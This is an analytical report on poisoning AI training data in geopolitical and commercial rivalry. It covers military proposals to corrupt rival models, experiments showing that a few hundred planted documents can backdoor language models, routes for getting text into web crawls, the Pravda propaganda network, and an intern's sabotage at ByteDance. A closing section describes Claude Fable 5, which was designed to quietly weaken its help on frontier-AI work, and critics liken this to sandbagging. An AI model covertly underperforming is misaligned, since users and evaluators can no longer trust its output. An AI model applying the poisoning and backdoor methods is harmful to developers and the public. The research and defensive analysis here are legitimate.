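Militaries increasingly use AI to advise commanders as well as to guide weapons. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems that would crawl the web for news, social media posts and business data, and predict unrest or political tension. The PLA wants such advice partly to make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officer corps. Anyone who can publish online could try to mislead such a system by posting false information for it to analyse, without tampering with its model.

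In *淺談中共「兵棋推演變革」*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, 張 advises the navy to develop similar ways of disrupting the PLA's war games, by contaminating the data and luring the software into mistakes. He fears that Chinese AI will be able to fill in missing information and so work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces.

*The Data Is the Target* (Probasco, November 2026) warned that such attacks could do more damage than the attacker intended. Advisory systems work better with more data, so armies mix secret intelligence with commercial and public sources, and each new source gives an enemy another way to attack the system. In one case the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Probasco presents the case as an example of the risks of mixing sources and does not suggest sabotage. But somebody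 who planted false shipping records to hide one cargo could accidentally cause the same kind of confrontation.

China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, has also warned about poisoned data. According to 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部警惕「AI投毒」 實施意識形態滲透*, a Taiwanese news report, the ministry said on 21 April 2026 that poisoning AI models was common in unfair commercial competition and might even involve espionage. The report mentions no specific foreign operation, and the ministry's examples were mostly fake product reviews that end up in chatbots' recommendations. The ministry told AI operators to check where their training text comes from and keep traceable records.

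China Military Online's *Beware of "data poisoning" by Japanese right-wing forces* (2026) accuses Japanese right-wing groups of feeding falsified material about the Second World War to leading international language models, and Japan's foreign ministry of funding the effort since 2015. Its author, Lu Hao, cites "recent media reports" and "multiple sources" without naming them. Even if the charge were true, the aim would be to change what people believe about history, and the models would be no worse at anything else.

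### American calls to pollute Chinese models

In the opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (C4ISRNET, March 2025), Chuck de Caro, a former information-warfare researcher for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, called for an American doctrine of AI countermeasures. His proposal starts with polluting the data that feeds Chinese language models. He compares this to chaff, the strips of foil that Britain dropped in the Second World War to fill German radar screens with false echoes.

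De Caro would give American weapons and tactics names that already bring up a lot of irrelevant material. He suggests calling a new fighter jet "Stormy Daniels", after the adult-film actress. He would also use pairs of everyday words such as "eBay" and "tire" as code names and pay a media agency to spread them across the internet. Chinese soldiers who asked a model about the weapon would waste time on useless answers.

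The comparison with chaff is weak. A radar operator had minutes to decide whether an echo was a bomber, while an AI developer has months to filter its data, and a language model can often infer from context which meaning of a name a user intends. American models would train on the same junk. At best the scheme would hide some facts about weapons, and a Chinese model would still write software or do mathematics as well as before.

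De Caro also recommends burning out chips with microwave weapons and exploiting Xi Jinping's hurry to modernise his forces. He suggests that governments might respond to threatening advances in AI with assassinations like those of five Iranian nuclear scientists.

Three months later Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer studying for a graduate degree, made a more careful case in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025). He wants the United States to secretly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' military AI before any war, so that their drones and reconnaissance systems misjudge what they see once fighting starts. He expects this to cost little, while the victim would have to spend heavily to find and repair the damage.

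Conti says only that corrupted data "may statistically increase the likelihood of misidentification". Suppose an enemy's software normally misses 5 per cent of American vehicles and poisoning raises this to 15 per cent. In a column of ten vehicles, it would then miss 1.5 on average instead of 0.5, and would still find eight or nine. The direct gain in this invented example is modest, though it could matter more if one surviving vehicle were enough for the mission.

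Conti expects much of the benefit to come from doubt. Commanders who stop trusting their targeting software might hesitate or go back to slower human judgement. But doubt, like deterrence, requires the victim to know that something is wrong. The United States could benefit from both secrecy and doubt only if the damage stayed hidden until war began and the doubt spread after that.

Conti prefers using people to hacking as a way to insert poisoned data. He thinks a compromised engineer on the adversary's staff would give the best chance of success, though he calls this the most difficult and riskiest method. The data could also enter through a foreign laboratory, a university, a military contractor or a store of training data. Somebody with direct access could add small distortions over a long period, or plant a backdoor. Conti believes such poisoning would be hard to detect and nearly impossible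 to attribute.

Conti supports this part of his plan with a figure from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* that more than 90 per cent of Chinese students who come to the United States for a doctorate in AI stay afterwards. The figure fits his argument badly, because those who stay have no direct access to Chinese military laboratories. The useful recruits would mostly be among the few who go home, and if Beijing believed that Washington was following Conti's advice, it would have reason to suspect everyone who returned.

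Conti concedes several risks. Adversaries are learning to verify their data and watch their models for odd behaviour. They could also poison American systems, which he considers particularly vulnerable because the US military and its suppliers rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. An adversary might keep using a system it knew was damaged and, if the system killed civilians, blame the United States, especially if it had found signs of interference. He also accepts that poisoning might reduce trust in AI worldwide.

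He thinks national security and the safety of American troops justify these risks, provided that lawyers and officials supervise the operations closely. A drone that has learned not to recognise an American tank may leave the tank alone, or it may attack a bus instead. He does not estimate how often a corrupted weapon would hit the wrong target.

The article carries a notice that the views are the author's own and not necessarily those of the army or the Department of Defense. But at least one outlet reported the proposal as something the United States already does.

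The American government has openly funded research into ways of poisoning AI, and says the purpose is defence. According to Lohn (2021), in the CSET policy brief *Poison in the Well*, military and intelligence funding led to the discovery of two such attacks. In one, researchers made tiny changes to pictures of frogs that caused a model to mistake aeroplanes for frogs. In the other, they hid a backdoor in a ready-made model that other developers might download. Defense One lists American programmes that look for backdoors and make models harder to fool. Like the Chinese testing software, this work produces knowledge that an attacker could use.

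### Who could lawfully order it

Conti's legal argument relies on Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers war and national defence. Title 50 defines covert action as activity by which the government intends to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging its role. The president must approve such an operation in a document called a finding, and the government must notify Congress. Conti envisages an intelligence agency running the operation with technical help from the Defense Department, as in the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden.

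He also relies on a Defense Department manual that lets military intelligence staff access and exploit foreign military technology. The manual does not mention data poisoning, and permission to study a system does not include permission to damage it. Authority for sabotage would therefore have to come mainly from the president's finding.

The Pentagon might be able to poison data over a network without a presidential finding. The legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities, and in 2018 Congress placed clandestine military operations in cyberspace in that category. The exemption would be much harder to apply to placing an agent inside a laboratory, the method Conti thinks most likely to succeed.

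American law determines only who in Washington may approve an operation. Governments disagree about whether secretly entering another country's computers by itself breaks international law. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule of sovereignty against this. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised intrusion into its systems might violate its sovereignty. The law professors Corn and Jensen thought that corrupting the data behind Chinese AI would probably fall short of a use of force.

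Lawyers often decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by comparing its effects with those of a conventional attack. A poisoned language model that writes poor reports would not qualify, but a poisoned guidance system that sends a missile into a city might. The harm could come years after the operation, through the decision of an officer who had never heard of it, so the government that ordered the poisoning could not be sure in advance whether it would count as force.

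Conti recommends that planners follow the principles of the law of armed conflict even in peacetime, when he says they are not binding. Planners would choose only military targets, avoid excessive harm to civilians and expect a concrete military advantage. These principles count heavily against sabotaging a frontier developer. An army may use the same general model as programmers, students and hospitals, and making it less capable would affect all of them. A backdoor that worked only in military settings would be easier to justify, but it would not slow the rival's progress in AI.

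### An agreement to leave shared resources alone

Andrew Lohn's *Poison in the Well* deals more with limiting attacks than with planning them. AI developers save time by sharing datasets, ready-made models and libraries of code, often without checking them. States had already exploited the same kind of trust in ordinary software. Russia's NotPetya malware, which used the software supply chain, was the most costly cyberattack up to 2021. Hackers whom investigators linked to China changed how products from the American company Juniper Networks generated a random number, which let them read encrypted traffic.

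Lohn proposes that the United States start an international discussion about the ethics of attacking shared AI resources and which should be off limits. He would begin with datasets and models for self-driving vehicles, because sabotaging them would mainly endanger civilians. He hopes that an agreed rule would deter some attackers and make a forceful response to the rest look legitimate.

The United States would have selfish reasons to respect such a rule. It is among the most advanced users of AI, so it has a lot to lose. American companies also run many of the platforms where developers share their work. When Lohn checked the main download site for the Python programming language in March 2021, Google's TensorFlow library had about four million downloads a month, while the Chinese library PaddlePaddle had 4,283. The count left out other download sites, so it understates the use of both.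 Lohn warns against aggression that would push rivals off American platforms, and China was already building alternatives to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. De Caro's plan to fill the web with junk would give China another reason to build them.

China's security ministry has warned about poisoned data, which suggests that China might see some benefit too. But such a rule would be hard to enforce when attribution is so uncertain. Armies also build self-driving vehicles, so the two sides could disagree about whether a driving dataset is civilian and protected or part of a weapons programme.

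Lohn's proposal would also leave out much of what matters most to frontier developers, because it covers resources that anyone can download and not the leading companies' private data and code. A government could keep its promise to leave public datasets alone while its agent inside a rival company rewrote training examples for the company's next model.

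## Corrupting a model during training: planted web data and a saboteur at ByteDance

The military writers who recommend poisoning a rival's training data assume that it works. Experiments since 2025 support part of that assumption by showing that a small amount of planted text can give a model a hidden, unwanted behavior. But the experiments used models far smaller than frontier ones and did not try to make a model less capable in general, which is what a competitor would usually want.

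### How little planted text it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. Under that assumption, attacking the largest models would be impractical, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant more of it. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science.

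The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pre-training.

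A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable each new token is. A rise of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in the poisoned models. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of that text, an attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

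Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller experiments. They taught a 6.9-billion-weight model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and they taught finished chatbots to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. In the chatbot experiments, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when the team increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

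Banerjee and Aarne take this result to suggest that a small number of documents can poison a language model of any size. They also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from poisoned data faster. But "any size" goes beyond what the experiment tested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model was much smaller than today's frontier systems, and that producing gibberish is much simpler than a behaviour like stealing data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

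The poisoned chatbots scored about as well on standard tests as chatbots trained on clean data. This helps an attacker who wants a backdoor, because nothing looks wrong, but not one who wants to make a rival's model worse. A trigger that came up constantly in ordinary work would make the model fail often, but the developer's own tests would probably reveal it, as they would any broad trigger.

### Whether the poison survives later training

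The 2025 experiment stopped before post-training. If post-training removed the poison, the low cost of planting it would hardly matter.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, summarises a 2024 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data to produce four effects. Three measurably survived post-training: writing gibberish, holding a false belief, and revealing private instructions. The fourth, a backdoor that made the model answer harmful requests, survived less well.

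In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues reported a more worrying result in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic and members of its fellowship programme, built agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pre-training data and used only clean data after that. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent run the attacker's chosen command whenever it met a trigger.

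The backdoor survived all three stages of post-training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion weights) ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest (600 million weights). With the other trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5 per cent. The poisoned and clean versions of the largest model averaged 58.5 and 58.3 per cent on general benchmarks, so a developer that looked only at those scores would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

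Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, since the effect grew with size, but they could not afford to test this. Their main result also needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. When they tried smaller doses with the weaker trigger, 2,500 documents produced the bad command on 1.4 per cent of requests, though this was in a single training run. For a frontier model trained on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent would be 10 billion tokens, more text than anybody could easily slip onto the web unnoticed. The danger to frontier models therefore depends on whether the amount needed stays constant for complicated behaviour, as it did for gibberish, or grows with the training set.

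Two other studies found that clean training can undo the damage. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in models of up to 8 billion weights during an early stage of post-training. A later stage, which used clean examples of better and worse answers, disabled it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues planted opinions instead of backdoors, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. A model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the promoted company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did before post-training, and 2.6 points more often afterwards. The smallest model recovered less than the larger ones, with the difference falling from 18.6 points to 7.4.

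| Experiment | Largest model | What the poison taught | After clean post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion weights | Write gibberish after a trigger | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion | Four different behaviours | Three persisted, one much less so |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Run an attacker's command after a trigger | Persisted, more strongly in larger models |
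| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | 8 billion | Answer harmful requests after a trigger | Disappeared |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Prefer one company to another | Mostly faded, especially in larger models |

Most of these seemingly contradictory results can be explained if post-training removes the bad behaviour that it directly works against, as it seems to. Developers work hard to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and the backdoors that made models answer such requests were the ones that faded or disappeared. Ordinary post-training doesn't teach a model how to react to a strange trigger that it never meets there, so a backdoor of that kind can stay. The planted opinions fit this explanation less well. Post-training doesn't obviously target a preference between two aircraft makers, but it does give the model practice at answering ordinary questions.

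If this explanation is right, it would be harder to lower a rival's general performance by poisoning its web data. A model that had learned to program badly from poisoned pages would go on to practise programming in post-training, where tests would expose its mistakes. Later training would therefore be best at repairing the kind of damage most useful to a competitor. No experiment here tested this directly.

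### From a web page to a training set

All of these experiments put the poison straight into the training data, whereas a real outsider would have to post it online with no guarantee that it would reach the training data. Graf and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, estimated how likely text posted as comments on other people's websites is to get through. Without posting anything online, they took pages that a public web archive had already collected, replaced the existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the software that one open developer uses to prepare its data.

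Of roughly 182,000 pages, 3.4 per cent had a comment section. The software that turns pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the comments. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then kept 5.5 per cent of those pages. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13 per cent, so roughly one attempt in 750 would succeed. Still, 0.13 per cent of the archive's pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of that developer's training documents.

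Graf and colleagues combine this figure with the 250 documents from the earlier experiment and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which would be feasible with automated commenting. This estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. Their comments averaged under 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, which read like normal sentences.

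Other routes are worse for the attacker. Text in online advertisements, for example, almost never reaches a training set, because the advertisement loads separately from the page. The leading companies may use stricter filters than the open developer in the study, or collect their pages differently, so the study's estimate gives only a rough idea of the odds elsewhere.

### The claim about DeepSeek R1

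Banerjee and Aarne write that such attacks are "already occurring in the wild". Their example is a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator and is known for getting chatbots to ignore their safety rules. In their account, he placed malicious text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass R1's safety rules.

If true, this would be the first known case of an outsider poisoning a leading developer's model through the open web. However, Banerjee and Aarne cite only one source for it, an article that Pliny wrote with a co-author. DeepSeek published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data included the text.

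What users saw could also have other explanations. Tricks for getting around safety rules circulate widely online, so R1 could have learned a similar one from somebody else's page. A chatbot connected to a search engine can also read a planted page when a user asks a question, with no effect on its training. Anyone can download R1, so a researcher could test the second explanation by running the model offline and checking whether the trick still works, but Banerjee and Aarne do not mention such a test. The experiments make the claim plausible, but it is unproven.

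Even by Pliny's account, R1 became easier to misuse but no less capable. That might embarrass DeepSeek, but it would not slow the company down.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots through planted text involves a coordinated group of websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spread pro-Russian propaganda in many European languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign information campaigns, exposed the network in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, the network had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators later concluded that its main purpose was apparently to get its text into AI training data, because it did not seem to be seeking human readers. They called this "LLM grooming".

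NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. The figure is often quoted as evidence that the grooming worked.

A 2025 study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found a much smaller effect. About 5 per cent of answers from four popular chatbots repeated Russian disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda websites. Alyukov's team thought the most likely reason was that certain obscure topics have few reliable pages, which leaves a chatbot with little else to draw on.

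The two figures may both be accurate, because the results depend heavily on the questions asked. NewsGuard asked about false stories that it already knew the network had spread, which is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter one. Neither figure shows that the network changed any model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web can find a Pravda article and repeat its claims as fact, even if its developer kept every such article out of the training data. Miyazono's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* mentions evidence that Russian websites produce propaganda to influence training, though the attempt may have failed.

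Developers can also remove the network's pages once they know about them. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the model's developers excluded websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and others on public lists of disinformation sources. They believed they were the first to filter state propaganda out of a language model's training data in this way. However, a list of websites does not catch copies. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, says that the network's material has also entered several language editions of Wikipedia, which few developers would want to exclude. It adds that human analysts read Wikipedia too, so a false claim there could mislead both a model and the person checking its answer.

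Planted propaganda does not make a model less capable, and a chatbot that repeats a false story about Ukraine does not slow its developer in the race. The Pravda network does show that a state-aligned group was willing to publish millions of articles on the chance that AI developers would collect them. Such a group could plant something other than propaganda, but there is no sign that this one has.

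### The intern at ByteDance

The clearest public case of someone interfering with model training at a major AI company happened at ByteDance in 2024. The culprit was an intern, and the case did not involve a foreign power or a competitor.

Rumours spread on Chinese social media in October 2024 that an intern had wrecked the training of ByteDance's language model. The sabotage was said to have affected more than 8,000 graphics processors, the chips used for training, and cost the company millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed the intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a training task, Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages*. But it called the stories about the chips and the losses "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. The company said the interference had affected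 a research project in the team that develops its commercial technology, but not official projects or other business.

In November ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, a postgraduate student at Peking University. It asked a Beijing court for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). The company alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources (TechNode, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering*, 2024). Soon afterwards a paper with Tian as first author won an award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences (Yicai Global, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award*).

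The outcome became widely known only in October 2026, when Tian was raising money for his own AI laboratory. According to 聯合新聞網's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*, the court had found that he broke his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) and forfeit all his wages. The payment is a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought. Two investment firms have since put $30 million into the laboratory, at a valuation of $200 million.

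Tian has admitted interfering, but reports of his explanation differ. In the Taiwanese account, he said he shut down another intern's project to free computing power for other researchers. According to the Hong Kong newspaper am730, which also draws on his interview with Bloomberg, he said he thought the other projects were worth less than his own and disrupted them to get more computing power for himself. He called it fighting violence with violence and conceded that it was wrong.

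Tian's motive fits Lazear's account of sabotage between colleagues, since he and the others wanted the same scarce chips. ByteDance's complaint was mainly about altered code, and no public evidence shows that he left hidden behaviour in any model, although Chinese commentators called what he did "poisoning".

The case shows how much access junior staff can have. An intern disrupted other people's training runs for some weeks at one of China's richest technology companies. Someone working for a foreign intelligence service would want to work more quietly, and would not need to make the training fail outright. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely because insiders know where the monitoring is weak, though the risk of prosecution deters some of them. They also worry about senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

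On the other hand, ByteDance caught him. The alleged tampering took place in June and July, and by August he was no longer at the company. A company knows who has access to its systems and can often record who changed what, so it has a better chance of identifying an insider than of tracing an anonymous comment on a website. But subtle sabotage is harder to notice, because a researcher whose experiments give slightly disappointing results may just try another idea instead of complaining, as they would if the experiments kept crashing. Companies probably catch the clumsiest saboteurs most often, so this case doesn't show that they catch most saboteurs.

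### The saboteur's difficulties

Planting text on a public website is a poor way to hurt one particular competitor, because the attacker cannot choose who collects it. A developer that alters its answers to a suspected copier, by contrast, knows who will receive them. American and Chinese developers use much of the same public data, so the planted text might also corrupt models from the attacker's own country.

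The attacker's government could warn its own companies which pages to leave out. It would have to give the list to every developer it wanted to protect, at home and in allied countries, and any of their employees could leak it. Developers it didn't warn might train on the poison. Poisoning material in a language that only the rival uses might help, and Graf and colleagues note that planted text could more easily dominate a language with few web pages. But the leading models on both sides learn mostly from languages with many pages, especially English and Chinese.

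The attacker also has little control over timing. A web crawler has to find the text, the developer has to include it in a new training set, and then the model has to go through months of training and testing before release. The damage might come too late to matter, which is also a risk for an operation that takes as long to prepare as Stuxnet did.

Banerjee and Aarne call this uncertain kind of attack "spray and pray", and the attacker may struggle to find out afterwards whether it worked. With a backdoor, the attacker can try the trigger on the public version of the model, although each try leaves a copy of the trigger in the company's records. If the aim was to make the model generally worse, the attacker has no such test, because they can see the model's scores but don't know what it would have scored otherwise. An intelligence agency might therefore abandon an operation that was succeeding.

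An insider avoids most of these problems. He can pick the target, study the filters, choose the moment and watch the results. That is probably why the American military lawyer who proposed poisoning Chinese military AI preferred recruiting an engineer to any other method. But using an insider brings back the risk of arrest, and if he confesses he can identify the government that recruited him.

### How well developers can find tampering

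Specialists agree that defences against poisoned data are weak. According to Hershkovitz, programs that screen training data miss examples designed to look valid. Auditing a finished model is expensive and can fail to detect small distortions in important places. Methods for removing the poison or tracing it to its source are costly and immature. He advises governments to assume that some poisoning will occur and to keep records of where data came from and how it entered each system.

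No method reliably finds a backdoor in a model when the developer does not know the trigger, and some attempts have made the problem worse. In experiments described in the TrojAI report, researchers trained models on examples meant to expose bad behaviour, but some of the models learned to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the problem. Miyazono, writing for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, says that there are "no known strategies" for detecting, preventing or mitigating tampering that creates a sleeper agent, another name for a model with a backdoor. That is too strong if taken literally, because developers can filter known bad sources, and in some experiments ordinary training on clean data removed the hidden behaviour.

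Reading the training data more carefully does not always help either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer. Researchers told a language model exactly how the poisoning worked and asked it to pick out the poisoned examples, but it still could not filter them out. In another experiment, a model generalised from its training examples and developed a trigger and a harmful response, neither of which appeared in the data.

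Some defences look more practical. Graf and colleagues suggest treating a page's comments differently from its main text, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to see what strangers have added. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by asking a person to approve risky commands. This works whatever the trigger is, because the agent must eventually run the harmful command. It would not help against lowered capability, because a model that has become slightly worse at programming does nothing forbidden.

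Good records may be the most useful defence against that kind of damage. If a developer suspected a batch of data, it could train two small models, one with the batch and one without, and compare them. This would cost far less than repeating the full run, but it would miss any effect that appears only in large models.

Miyazono proposes that the American government test the companies' defences directly, through a $250 million pilot under a new AI Security Office, run jointly by the defence and commerce departments. Some teams would plant harmless but detectable poison in sources of training data and try to break into the companies' systems, while other teams would try to stop them. He thinks IARPA's TrojAI programme, the intelligence research effort behind the report above, addresses the right problem but is too small and does not work closely enough with the leading developers.

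Such a test could settle whether planted text reaches a frontier model and survives everything the developer does to it, which the small experiments cannot. However, the timetable looks too short. The attacking teams would start work on day 60 and demonstrate their poison in released models by day 180. In those four months, a crawler would have to collect the text, and a company would have to train a model on it, finish post-training and release the model.

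## Claude Fable 5: hidden limits on work that could build a competing model

Many AI researchers, including some at Anthropic's competitors, use Claude to help write their code. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its newest model would quietly give less help with building frontier models. It abandoned the secrecy within about two days.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version with the same weights for a small group of approved partners. Fable 5 came with new classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. An older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer any request in these areas, and the user would see a notice.

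A fourth restriction appeared only in the system card, a 319-page document on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, quotes the original in full. In it, Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be less effective on "requests targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development". The examples were building the software that runs pre-training or the systems that spread training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

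In these cases Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer without notifying the user. It would do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, or giving the model a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The effect on those organisations could still have been large. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 per cent of organisations, and these used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limits would have weakened the responses to 30 per cent of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would have been 3 per cent.

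Anthropic gave two reasons for the limits. It worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might pose the same risks as its own with weaker safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe the danger was. It also wanted to enforce its terms of service, which already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A written ban would not stop companies willing to break it, so Anthropic built the restriction into the product.

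The limits fit the second reason better than the first. They depended on the subject of a request, so they would have slowed a careful competitor as much as a reckless one. They also left Anthropic free to use the model in its own research. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that the frontier would therefore keep advancing while the imbalance of power grew (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A review of the system card, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, says Anthropic's motives may have been partly commercial but were legitimate either way.

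The quoted passage named no company or country as a target. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* inferred that Anthropic was worried about rivals, especially in China. The review of the system card says Anthropic later clarified that foreign adversaries were the main target, because terms of service and account bans hardly affect them, but the public statement the review quotes does not mention this.

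### Why this was not a defence against distillation

The hidden limits were separate from the measures against distillation, though they are often mistakenly described as one of them. The original passage contrasted them with the distillation measures, which users could see. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still lists distillation attempts and the acceleration of frontier AI development as separate targets.

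Someone who copies a model by training on its answers can use answers on almost any subject, so the hidden limits would have missed a copier who asked Fable 5 a million questions about law. An engineer who asks Fable 5 to fix training software wants the repaired software and may never train anything on the answer, so the limits could also have caught a start-up that had never copied anyone's model. Altering the answers given to suspected copiers is meant to spoil their training data, whereas these limits made Fable 5 a worse assistant.

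### The objections to hidden limits

Criticism began within hours of the release, and some of it came from AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) objected to a model that silently corrupts its replies to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

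The main complaint was that users could no longer trust the results. They could try another tool if the model refused a request, but if it gave a slightly poor answer, they could not tell whether the cause was a hidden limit or an ordinary mistake. Earlier in 2026, developers had complained that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse. Hidden limits would have added another possible explanation that they could not check. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that users also worried about paying for a model that did not do what they expected. Fable 5 customers might have paid twice the price of Opus for an answer that was no better.

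The limits could also have harmed people who were not building competing models. Safety researchers train models and study their inner workings, often with methods that frontier developers also use. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes asking many friends in the field whether their work would trigger the limits. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all. Anthropic's earlier classifiers often flagged harmless requests, and user complaints helped improve them. But users cannot complain about a restriction they do not notice, and Anthropic could widen it without outsiders knowing for sure.

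Hidden limits would also distort evaluations. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Anthropic reports 88 per cent for Mythos 5 and 84.3 per cent for Fable 5. The visible safeguards help to explain the gap, because they redirected 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8. An outside group testing Fable 5 on frontier AI development would have had no record of when the hidden limits applied. It might therefore have underestimated the model's ability at this work, and how much AI could speed up its own development.

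The policy was also hard to reconcile with another part of the same system card, which examines how a model with harmful goals of its own might cause a catastrophe. One way is by undermining research at other large AI developers. Safety researchers have long worried about a model that appears to help while secretly doing less than its best. The essay points out that Fable 5 would have behaved in much the same way on Anthropic's instructions.

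### The case for hiding them

The best argument for hidden limits is that visible ones are easier to probe. An attacker who sees a notice knows that the classifier has caught the request, and can reword it until the notice stops appearing. A program can automate this. The essay cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK AI Security Institute, which used such feedback to find general ways around Anthropic's classifiers. If the only sign of a restriction is a slightly weaker answer, the attacker has to judge the quality of every reply, which is slow and takes expertise.

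*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a related explanation that Anthropic gave after the criticism. Anthropic said that visible safeguards have to withstand probing, and making them strong enough takes time. Hidden safeguards, which secretly weaken answers, can be narrower, so Anthropic could release the model quickly and still affect very few harmless requests. With visible safeguards, a quick release would have meant openly blocking many more requests.

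It is uncertain how well the secrecy would have worked against a determined rival. One commenter on the essay predicted that Chinese developers would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Another replied that this would be hard for someone who had never seen the model's unrestricted work. That is probably true of a single answer, but a large company could give Fable 5 the same programming problem in two versions, one that mentioned training a frontier model and one disguised as weather forecasting. If the resulting code passed its tests 60 per cent of the time in the first version and 80 per cent in the second, 100 trials of each would make chance an unlikely explanation, and the company would also know that the disguise worked.

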